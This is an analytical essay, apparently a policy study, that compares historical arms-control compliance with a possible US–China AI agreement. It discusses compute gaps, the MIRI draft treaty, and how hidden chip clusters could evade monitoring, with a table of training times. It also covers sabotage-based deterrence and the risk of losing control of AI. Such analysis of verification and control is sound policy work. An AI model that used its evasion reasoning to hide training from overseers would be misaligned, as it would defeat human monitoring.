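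A resentful state can try to renegotiate instead of cheating, as Turkey did. The Lausanne treaty of 1923 required it to demilitarise the Straits between the Mediterranean and the Black Sea, and British, French and Italian officials sat on the commission that observed them. Burns and Urquidi report that Turkey was never happy with these terms, but they found no support for rumours that it was breaking them. Starting in 1932, Turkey asked for changes and hinted that it might otherwise act alone. At a conference in Montreux in 1936, the other powers agreed to let it fortify the Straits again.

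Finland and Austria also lived for decades under arms limits dating from the Second World War and its aftermath. According to the chapters Tanner collected, Finland bought aircraft and missiles that its peace treaty prohibited, partly by reinterpreting the clauses, and freed itself from the last restrictions in 1990. Austria spent more than twenty years trying to loosen a ban on rockets. Neither country renounced its treaty in anger. Both were small and close to Soviet power, so their patience probably came more from caution than from contentment.

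Resentment seems to shape what a government wants to do about a treaty, while the likelihood of enforcement determines when it can act. Russia in 1870, Germany in 1935 and Turkey in 1936 all acted when the other powers were unlikely to fight. The main difficulty for this view is the German army's secret treaty violations in the 1920s. Its officers hated the treaty, but they also believed it left Germany defenceless, and either motive could have led them to train tank crews in the Soviet Union.

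Cheating can also cause resentment. Burns and Urquidi note that French intelligence consistently overestimated Germany's violations, which made French leaders less willing to revise the treaty, and their refusal increased hostility between the two countries. The cheating may therefore have caused some of the grievance that Hitler later exploited.

### Secret arming

According to the covert-breakout objection, weak states will cheat most on equalising weapons, meaning those that could cancel a rival's lead. The hidden nuclear work of Iraq before 1991, North Korea, Libya, Iran and probably Syria fits this prediction. But other states cheated on weapons that could not have cancelled a rival's lead, as Japan did with its cruisers and Russia with its missile. Some weak states also did not pursue an equalising weapon when they might have, including Iraq after 1998 and Iran in the first years of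 its deal.

Part of the pattern may arise because governments search much harder for hidden bombs than for overweight ships. But some nuclear violations may have been missed too. The world heard about Romania's plutonium because a new government reported it, and other governments may have started such work and abandoned it without telling anybody.

### Fear of attack

The best evidence that fear of attack stops a weak state from admitting inspectors comes from Saddam's palaces in the 1990s and from Iran since the bombing of 2025. Egypt, however, has accepted foreign observers for more than forty years despite having a much stronger neighbour. Those observers watch a thinly populated desert far from the country's leaders, and Israel has not been trying to overthrow the Egyptian government. Weak states seem to find inspection intolerable when it exposes how the regime protects itself and the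 other side wants the regime gone.

Fear can also make a weak state arm openly. Burns and Urquidi recount that Turkey and Hungary broke the armistices of 1918 by rearming to drive out forces they saw as invaders. The main Allied powers could have crushed either country, but both governments rearmed anyway because they thought they would lose territory whether they complied or not.

Denying access can also mislead the stronger side. Japan kept foreign naval officers out of the Pacific islands it governed for the League of Nations, and American officers came to believe it was fortifying them in breach of the Washington treaty. Japanese records did not support this, according to Burns and Urquidi, but the suspicion helped convince Americans that Japan would not honour any agreement. The United States made a similar mistake about Iraq, though it was right to be suspicious of North Korea in 1993.

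### Other explanations for the same record

The agreements tended to last when the stronger side kept its promises and to fail when it did not. The limits in Sinai and in Germany since 1990 have lasted, while the Iran deal fell apart after the United States left. But Japan and Nazi Germany abandoned naval agreements that the other side had mostly kept. A weaker state's violations can also lead the stronger side to stop keeping its promises, as when the United States stopped sending oil to North Korea after discovering its secret enrichment programme.

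A selection effect may also explain compliance, since most NPT members had no use for a bomb and Germany soon wanted a smaller army anyway. Lippert and Becker's finding that most European agreements left the military balance unchanged is consistent with this. Selection explains less about Iraq and Iran, which gave up a great deal.

Domestic political change may explain more about compliance than the power gap does. Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement*, as summarised by New Books Network (2026), that the uncertainty caused by such change, for example by a new leader or social unrest, can make arms agreements possible. The cases suggest that political change also affects whether agreements last. Germany left its agreement shortly after Hitler's appointment, and Japan left shortly after the retirement of its pro-treaty officers, while Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the illegal radar that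 his predecessors had built.

Compliance changed in both Iraq and Iran without a change of leader. Saddam Hussein hid weapons, destroyed them, shut out inspectors and readmitted them, all within twelve years. Iran made its nuclear deal under President Hassan Rouhani and began to exceed the limits under him too, after the American government had changed.

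## The AI gap between the United States and China, and whether it helps a deal

In most of the earlier cases, the stronger side had more ships, soldiers or money. People usually measure the AI gap between the United States and China in compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems, which comes mainly from specialised chips. China is far behind on that measure, but its best models trail the best American ones by only some months. An agreement that looks very unequal in chips may therefore look nearly equal in what each side's models can do.

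### Why compute is the usual measure

A developer trains a model by running thousands of chips for weeks or months to adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, so that the model predicts its training data better. Performance improves fairly predictably with more computing power and data, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Computing power also limits how many customers a company can serve and how many experiments its researchers can run. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American company that makes the Claude models, argues that talent, data and better methods all matter but that none of them helps much without enough chips.

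Compute is also easier to count than talent or ideas. The largest data centres use as much power as a city, and only a few companies make advanced chips. Since 2022 the United States has used this concentration to restrict sales to China of the most advanced chips and the machines that make them.

But compute is an imperfect guide to a model's abilities. Anthropic wrote in its May paper that most performance gains have historically come from using more compute. In December 2026 the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had dominated recent progress. Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had typically estimated. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true if companies now use much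 of their compute for experiments. In that case, a country's total compute is a better guide to how fast its models will improve than to how good they are today.

### Far behind in chips, months behind in models

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The gap in chip output is similar. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans that forecasts Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power in 2026 as the American chipmaker Nvidia. It also cites a study that estimates the United States would have about eleven times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls.

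| Measure | China compared with the United States |
|---|---|
| Huawei's Horinger site and Colossus 2, November 2026 | About 7% |
| Huawei's and Nvidia's chip output, 2026 | 4% |
| Huawei's and Nvidia's chip output, 2027 (forecast) | 2% |
| All AI compute, if Washington tightens its controls | About 9% |
| Best public models | Several months behind |

The chip output figures probably overstate the gap in usable compute, because they leave out the foreign chips that Chinese developers can use. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Current controls don't stop this, because they cover the sale of chips but not remote access. On the other hand,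 the comparison with Nvidia leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design themselves.

Anthropic says Chinese models are close to American ones in large part because of distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. It accuses Chinese companies of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect those answers from American models. It also credits China with world-class researchers. The American lead may be larger than public models suggest, because companies sometimes hold back their strongest systems. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software.

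China has two advantages that don't show up in the compute figures. Its electricity is abundant and cheap, so its developers are short of chips but not of power. Its chips are also improving. The Chinese developer DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's newest chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to the news site TechNode.

China's other advantage is in open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reported that in early December Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked first among these models on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. A November report by the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb and DoorDash among the American companies that use Chinese open models, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news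 site. China therefore has influence over how the rest of the world uses AI, even though it has far fewer chips.

### The argument that a lead brings China to the table

Anthropic argues that talks with China are most likely to be productive when the United States has a large lead in capabilities. It wants Washington to close the gaps in its chip controls and punish distillation, and thinks this could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Such a lead would give the United States leverage over Beijing on AI governance. It would also reduce the pressure on companies to release models before testing them properly, and on governments to avoid regulation for fear of falling behind. Less pressure would make American companies more careful even if China signed nothing, so only the leverage affects whether a deal happens.

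Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. Chinese companies sell cheaper rivals to its products, and the policies it recommends would deprive them of chips and of answers copied from Claude. Readers therefore have good reason to look for evidence, but the paper offers little. It describes a future in which the lead gives Washington leverage, but cites no past negotiation in which a technological lead had that effect.

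Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI talks, made a similar argument during the Beijing summit of May 2026. He told CNBC on 14 May that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance" and that this was why Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails, Lawder reported for Reuters. The Sun Daily's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks* (2026) quotes him as saying in the same interview that the Chinese were "substantially behind us". Bessent was speaking to an American audience and has to defend talks with a rival, so he had reason to present them as a product of American strength.

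The best evidence for Bessent's view is the Chinese reaction to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five weeks before the summit. One Chinese cybersecurity analyst, quoted by Anthropic, compared China to someone still sharpening swords while the other side had set up a Gatling gun. That alarm may well have made Beijing more eager to talk, but one analyst's remark cannot show what the government thought.

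The history of the talks gives the view less support. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to discuss AI in November 2023, when Chinese models were further behind by most measures than they are now. Officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024, and the R Street Institute complains that Beijing sent diplomats without technical expertise. By 2026 the gap between models had narrowed and the talks went further. But the models had also become far more capable of doing harm, and the two governments now had a trade truce to protect, so the comparison doesn't show that a smaller lead helps. The larger lead of 2023 was clearly not enough to produce serious talks.

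### Chinese memories of unequal treaties

Tong Zhao, who studies Chinese security policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, doubts that an American lead in AI helps a deal. In *The Economist* of 9 May 2026, he said that Chinese strategists distrust deals with a technologically superior party and recall the "unequal treaties" of the 19th century. After defeating China in the First Opium War, Britain used the 1842 Treaty of Nanjing to make it hand over Hong Kong Island, open five ports to British trade and pay an indemnity. Later treaties with several powers exempted foreigners from Chinese courts and limited China's tariffs. Britain and the United States gave up their legal privileges only in 1943.

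On this view, a wider American lead could delay a deal, because China would prefer to catch up before negotiating. China's conduct over nuclear weapons fits that prediction. When the Trump administration pressed China to join nuclear talks with Russia in 2020, Fu Cong, the foreign ministry's head of arms control, said China would gladly join if the United States came down to its level. Since then, China has expanded its arsenal quickly.

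However, China has also accepted arms agreements that left it behind. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 after 45 nuclear tests, when the United States had conducted more than a thousand. (Neither country has ratified the treaty, and American officials have accused China of small tests since then, which it denies.) That treaty bans the same thing for everyone, whereas a ceiling on warheads at 2020 levels would have formally recorded China's inferiority. Zhao's point may therefore apply mainly to agreements that would fix the American lead in place, such as a freeze on each country's compute. Chinese strategists have less reason to feel humiliated by a rule that binds both sides equally, though they may still suspect that the stronger side will enforce it selectively.

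American arguments for keeping a lead are unlikely to reduce that suspicion. Anthropic says it hopes for peaceful relations and respects the Chinese people, but it also wants democracies to use their lead to set the rules for AI and to deter Chinese aggression. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that signing an agreement would not end chip controls. Iraq's leaders reached a similar conclusion about sanctions in 1998 and then stopped cooperating.

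### Why the leader may not want a deal

Most of this debate concerns China's motives, but the stronger side also has to agree. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and let the other side monitor it. The agreement would not limit AI, but each side would get warning of what the other was about to build.

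Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, argues that both states would want this only if they expect development to continue and neither thinks a small, temporary lead will turn into a lasting monopoly. Each must also stand to lose more from an emergency effort to catch up after a surprise than it gains from keeping its own work secret. A leader that expects its advantage to become permanent would have no incentive to join, because warning its rival would weaken that advantage, though the side that is behind might still welcome monitoring.

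An example with invented numbers shows how demanding this is. Suppose the leader gains 1 from mutual warning if the race stays open, but loses 9 by giving warning if it would otherwise have gained a lasting monopoly, because the rival catches up in time. If p is the chance the leader gives to a monopoly, it gains from the agreement only if (1 − p) × 1 is greater than p × 9, so it should refuse if it thinks that chance is above 10 per cent. If the loss were 4, it could accept with a chance of up to 20 per cent.

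This is a problem for Anthropic's argument. Anthropic expects a lead in compute to become a lead in algorithms and then a durable lead in AI, as models increasingly help to build their successors. It also calls the rivalry a continuing contest with no finish line, so it doesn't predict a final monopoly. Still, the more an American government believed that its lead would reinforce itself, the less it would expect to gain from an agreement that gave part of the lead away. A large lead might make China more willing to accept limits and the United States less willing to offer anything in exchange.

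American officials have already shown some of this reluctance. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that President Trump, after meeting Xi at the White House in September, said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent had said in May that the United States did not want to stifle innovation. Neither remark shows that the officials expect a permanent monopoly, since a government may also refuse limits because its companies dislike them.

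Daley's argument is also limited, because it treats the rival as the only danger. The United States may want some agreements for reasons unrelated to who is ahead. If terrorists or criminals used a powerful model, or if a developer lost control of one, both countries could suffer. A leader can cooperate against those dangers while giving up little of its lead. Anthropic's argument is stronger here, because a government with a comfortable lead can spend more time on such problems.

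### The expectation that China would cheat

Some American writers reject any binding deal, whatever the size of the American lead. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank sceptical of arms control, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) claim that Beijing wants an agreement because it "intends to cheat". They argue that American courts would hold American companies to the rules, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored them. They add that China is behind in hardware and leading models, so it gains by slowing everyone else down. They agree with Bessent that China wants to talk because it is behind, but they see this as a reason to refuse.

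Their evidence about China's intentions is mostly China's record on trade agreements and its support for its own technology companies. That record justifies some caution, but breaking a trade rule to protect an industry is different from breaking an arms agreement when the other side may respond by rearming. They also compare China with Germany under the Treaty of Versailles. The comparison supports their point about enforcement, since the Allies knew about German violations and did little. But Germany accepted its terms under threat of invasion. China has nuclear weapons, so nobody could impose an AI agreement on it, and it could refuse terms it did not mean to keep.

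Dodge and Hochberg also contend that nobody can inspect or cap chip use, model weights or engineering talent. According to a note in the article, Claude wrote most of the section that makes this argument, and Dodge and Hochberg edited it. The argument fits poorly with their main recommendation, which is strict controls on the export of chips, software and cloud access to China. They admit that the present controls are poorly enforced, but think that better enforcement could preserve the West's advantage for up to ten years. If governments can trace chips well enough to keep them out of China, they can probably learn something about how many chips China has, though not what the chips are used for, which is much harder to find out.

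The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, takes a milder position. It welcomes talks but opposes binding limits, because a research programme that complies with a treaty looks just like one that doesn't. Besides the Washington naval treaty, its main example is the Soviet Union's secret breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. The breach is a fair warning about bans without inspectors, but it is weaker evidence that the treaty put honest states at a disadvantage, since the United States had renounced such weapons before the treaty.

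R Street would prefer a crisis hotline, like the one between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War, and some shared understanding about military uses of AI. It also objects to the Treasury leading the talks, because financial officials may be tempted to secure commitments that they are not equipped to judge.

A Chinese company might also choose to limit its models' dangerous abilities. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025, according to Anthropic's paper. But in October 2026 Moonshot said that it had removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web. This was a modest sacrifice, since the model's predecessor had scored 33 per cent, but Moonshot made it without a treaty requiring it.

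### What the two governments have agreed

At the May summit, the two delegations discussed a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. In September the two countries held the first AI dialogue within their trade negotiations, during the eighth round, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in Global Times, a newspaper the Communist Party controls. Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

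The two governments described the agreement in slightly different words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using the Trump administration's name for AI in general, and said the next exchange would happen "by November 2026". China said "in November 2026". Neither statement defined an incident or set a deadline for reporting one.

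Some people in China wanted the November round to fill those gaps. On 2 October Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested that the two sides agree on what counts as a major risk and which losses of control a country must report. It also proposed deadlines for reporting and consequences for failing to report. This proposal was more demanding than anything the two governments had announced. It does not fit the claim that China wants only vague promises, though the commentary does not commit the government.

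On 10 November Bessent said in New York that the coming Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as adding that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" and that the agreement had nothing to do with competition.

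China's account of the meeting is less specific. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), a Xinhua report, says Xi called for better coordination against the security risks of AI and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention an agreement on military decisions. Biden and Xi had already affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would extend that principle to all major military operations, but neither "major" nor human involvement is defined. More than a week after the meeting, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how this would work.

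It is unclear whether the November session of the AI dialogue took place. The Xinhua report on Shenzhen mentions no session, and an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November still described the next round as scheduled for that month. Washington may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. Neither government seems to have published results from a separate meeting, such as common tests or rules for the incident channel.

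The commitments so far do almost nothing to reduce the American lead, as Daley's argument would predict. They cover accidents, criminals and human control, and none limits compute or model capabilities. They also contain little that outsiders could catch either side breaking. Meanwhile, the United States has continued trying to preserve its lead. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), published the day after the Shenzhen meeting, reports analysts' warnings that new American curbs on AI chips could strain the improvement in relations.

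## How an unequal AI agreement could be kept or broken

The United States and China have not yet agreed to limit AI itself, so the only way to judge how each might behave under such limits is to examine a proposal. One of the most detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. It thinks that superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at every cognitive task, would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would halt progress towards it, possibly for decades. They describe their numbers as guesses. The main terms are these:

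- No country may allow a training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations.
- A run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either can refuse.
- Within 120 days, every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips must be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- A council made up at first of the United States and China runs the treaty by consensus, and each can veto the decisions of its technical staff.

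These limits are the same for both countries, but each would give up something different. The United States has much more compute, so it would give up training runs that China could not match. China would give up the chance to catch up by training better models. The draft also lets companies keep running the models they already have, and the United States has slightly better models and far more chips to run them on. The United States would therefore lose much of its advantage in building future AI but keep its advantage in using existing AI.

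The council would protect China in a way that Germany and Iraq were never protected, because the stronger side could not change the terms alone. But the same rule would make it hard to act against either founding member. The council has to approve short-notice inspections, so a member under suspicion could apparently veto an inspection of itself. Under the draft, each country would also rely on its own intelligence services.

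### Could secret work erase the gap?

In Coe and Vaynman's bargaining model, a wider power gap makes cheating more tempting only if the forbidden weapon keeps its value as the gap grows. Whether advanced AI would keep its value depends on how decisive the first success would be.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, assumes that the first country to build AI that can do all human cognitive work dominates its rival militarily and economically, and that the second gets roughly nothing. If so, a country's earlier shortage of chips would stop mattering on the day its secret project succeeded. AI would be the most powerful equalising weapon yet, and the agreement would need almost perfect monitoring.

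There are reasons to doubt Tan's assumption. A country needs chips to run a model as well as to train it. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips might produce a strong model but could run only a limited number of copies, and moving the model to large data centres would risk exposing it to the monitors there. Neither country has so far turned a temporary lead in models into lasting dominance. But those models were much weaker than the ones the treaty is meant to prevent, so Tan's assumption could still be right.

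The stronger side may also be tempted to cheat, which is unusual. The United States had no reason to cheat on the ban it imposed on Iraq, because it already had the banned weapons. Neither side of an AI agreement has superintelligence, and the United States has more chips and better models, so a secret American attempt to build it would be more likely to succeed than the other side's. But the United States also has less to gain from cheating, because it starts from a better position.

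In the earlier example of a wide gap and an equalising weapon, the weaker state had a 20 per cent chance of finishing the weapon in each round. If that chance rises above about 22 per cent, the agreement fails in the model even when the other side is certain to detect every failed attempt. Whether the agreement holds therefore depends on how far a secret project could get before anyone noticed and responded.

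### Data centres, battleships and algorithms

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) sorted 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Widespread use matters because an inspector who visits one site also learns about much else. Battleships were easy to recognise, so the naval powers could limit them without inspectors. Nuclear plants are hard to classify as military or civilian, but they are isolated, so states could admit inspectors without exposing the rest of their armed forces.

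Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are in widespread use and hard to classify as military or civilian. They place five technologies there: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. States reached an agreement on only one, biotechnology, and that agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to join this group, because military and civilian systems may differ only in code that no government wants to show a rival.

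Their prediction fits algorithms and finished models better than it fits data centres. A new training method can exist on a laptop or in a researcher's head, which makes it even easier to hide than a germ laboratory. The largest data centres are as hard to hide as a battleship, but a battleship's purpose was obvious on sight, whereas the same chips can answer customers' questions or train a forbidden model. A data centre is therefore more like a uranium enrichment plant, which satellites can find but which inspectors must visit to determine how it is being used.

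A technology can also become easier to classify. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964, partly because they used the same boosters and launch sites for military missiles and space rockets. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites, and the Americans stopped asking for inspections. The MIRI draft would gather AI chips in declared facilities, away from most other computers, to create a similar separation.

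A hidden cluster of 16 H100 chips would need about two years to break the ban. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second when it runs at about half its top speed in the low-precision arithmetic that suits training. Sixteen of them perform 1.6 × 10^16, so they need about 6.3 × 10^7 seconds to reach 10^24. The table gives the times for larger clusters and for a run of 10^26 operations, which is closer to the training runs of today's leading models. The last column summarises Scher and colleagues' views on finding clusters of each size.

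| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations | Could others find the cluster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 198 years | Probably very hard |
| 100 | 116 days | 32 years | Perhaps hard |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 116 days | Probably |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Yes |

The weak point is a cluster of a few hundred to a thousand chips. Many companies could afford a thousand, which would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, and could use them to break the ban in 12 days. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft says that a country would have five days just to answer an inquiry about a suspected breach. The first breach might not be very dangerous, since Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expected AI to become a threat. A thousand chips would need three years to reach 10^26 operations.

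That margin is shrinking. Jared Kaplan's figure for most of Anthropic's 2026 models is fewer than 10^26 operations. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心, reports, citing the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish, that these include some of the most advanced models and that many took far fewer operations. Ten thousand chips could therefore train a leading model in under four months.

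Better algorithms also cut the operations needed for the same result to about a third each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 10^25 in two years, which 1,000 chips could perform in roughly four months. After a little over four years, it could be trained within the treaty's limit. Progress may now be faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the error rate of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Extra compute may explain part of this acceleration.

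Scher and colleagues foresaw this problem, so their draft also restricts research into better training methods. They would enforce the restriction through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The Soviet germ weapons programme is a discouraging precedent, because it employed tens of thousands of people yet stayed largely hidden for more than a decade.

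Another option is to limit what models can do instead of how much compute goes into them. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan welcomed the idea but noted that the measure leaves out that later training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Loss may follow a model's abilities more closely than compute does, but it is much harder for another country to check. Satellites can find a data centre, whereas measuring loss would require access to the model itself.

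### What inspectors would learn

Daley describes how efforts to check compliance could defeat themselves. A government that fears spying restricts what monitors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stronger proof, which requires more access and so increases the fear of spying. Better technology can make this worse, because AI tools could combine records of chip use with satellite images, power consumption and job advertisements to work out when a laboratory will finish its next model, or how quickly a country could mobilise its chips for war.

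How much proof a government demands is also partly a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that neither number came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

Measurements that establish one fact and reveal little else might slow this cycle. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the similar-looking SS-25, and inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). An equivalent for AI would be a chip that produces a cryptographic record of how much work it has done without revealing the training method. Daley wants the inspected country to be able to check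 what monitoring systems collected, kept and passed on, a property he calls filterability. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of extra information in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that the methods would withstand a determined state.

Chips with reliable built-in monitoring may be two to five years away, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues use. Until then, their draft treaty relies on inspectors at the site. A developer planning a medium-sized training run would have to show all its training code and data to the inspectors, who could not take copies away.

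American companies would probably strongly resist such inspections. Anthropic let METR, an independent evaluator, study how far AI was speeding up its research, then removed from the published account most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying it removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had still seen the evidence, so a trusted inspector can learn a good deal if it keeps the details private. Chinese government inspectors in America and American ones in China would not start with that trust.

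The security risk is more direct than the loss of trade secrets. Scher and colleagues favor gathering chips in declared facilities partly because this makes them "easier to surveil and strike in a crisis of confidence". They see this as a deterrent to cheating, but it is also a clear example of the transparency–security trade-off. The risk would be greater for China, because a country with fewer chips loses a larger share of them with each site destroyed. The draft also mentions chips that the council could switch off remotely. The council's consensus rule would protect China from an American order to switch off its chips, but Chinese officials would still have to trust that an American-designed chip contained no backdoor.

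### What China would gain

Iraq and Iran expected relief from sanctions in return for compliance, and China's equivalent would be access to AI chips. Under the draft, members could normally buy these chips from one another, while countries outside the treaty normally could not. Letting China buy them would reverse current American policy. Washington could still block sales of the machines that make chips, since those sales need the council's consent, so China would remain partly dependent on foreign suppliers until its own industry caught up.

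Iran's experience suggests how China might judge a US promise to export chips. Trump ended the sanctions relief that Obama had granted, and a president could likewise stop chip exports that a predecessor had allowed. A treaty approved by two-thirds of the Senate would be somewhat firmer, but the United States has left ratified arms treaties too. Chips also wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so China would need the promise to last through several presidencies. Delivering chips early would help, because China could not lose them all at once, but American opponents of the deal would see that as rewarding a rival in advance.

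China has a better remedy than Iraq or Iran had. It could retaliate by resuming the training of large models or by restricting exports of rare-earth minerals, as it did during the trade dispute of 2025. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that fear of a response in kind has done more than legal status to make states comply with arms agreements. If they are right, the American promise would be believable mainly because China could retaliate if the United States broke it. That holds only while each country can hurt the other about equally, so a rapidly growing American lead would make the promise less believable.

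The terms for leaving are less believable. A member would have to give 12 months' notice and then help the others ensure that it could not build superintelligence after leaving. Japan gave two years' notice in 1934 but kept its shipyards. Neither superpower seems likely to let its rival disable its data centres as a condition of leaving, so a government determined to go would have reason to ignore the procedure and move quickly.

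### Sabotage as a substitute for trust

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a way to restrain both countries without a treaty. Hendrycks runs an AI safety nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that tried to win sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might start with covert cyberattacks on training runs, move on to open attacks on power supplies, and bomb data centres as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues think this expectation would discourage both sides from trying.

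The threat of attacks on data centres would give the weaker side a means of enforcement, which it lacked in most of the historical cases. Germany could not have stopped France from rearming, but a Chinese cyberattack could damage an American data centre. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that such deterrence would slow both countries, whereas a race speeds both up. It also warns that the arrangement could become unstable if AI makes data centres very hard to hack or secretly sabotage, because missiles would then be the only threat left.

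One important weakness of the Cold War comparison is that a dangerous training run may look like an ordinary one, while nobody could mistake a large nuclear attack for anything else. A country might therefore attack on a false alarm, as the United States did in Iraq, or miss a dangerous project.

Sabotage also has a mixed record of stopping weapons programmes. Iraq expanded its nuclear programme after the raid on Osirak, and Iran enriched uranium to a higher level after the sabotage at Natanz. An attack may delay an AI project even less, since developers regularly save copies of partly trained models and can restart from them elsewhere. The researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney criticise the proposal in "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work" (2025).

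China's nuclear arsenal makes an American preventive attack on its data centres much less likely than the attacks on Iraq and Iran were. The greater danger may come from China, the weaker side. If Chinese leaders believed that an American lead was about to become permanent, they might act while they still could. Taiwan would be an obvious target because its factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. But a war there would also cut China off from many of its own suppliers and might bring in the United States, so only a very strong fear of losing the AI race would justify it.

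The MIRI draft also allows force, but only in emergencies or after other measures have failed. The reasons must be made public, and the council reviews the action afterwards. These rules might reduce the danger of a hasty attack. But the review would mean little if one of the two founding members used force against the other, since each could veto a finding against itself.

### Private companies, speed and a shared danger

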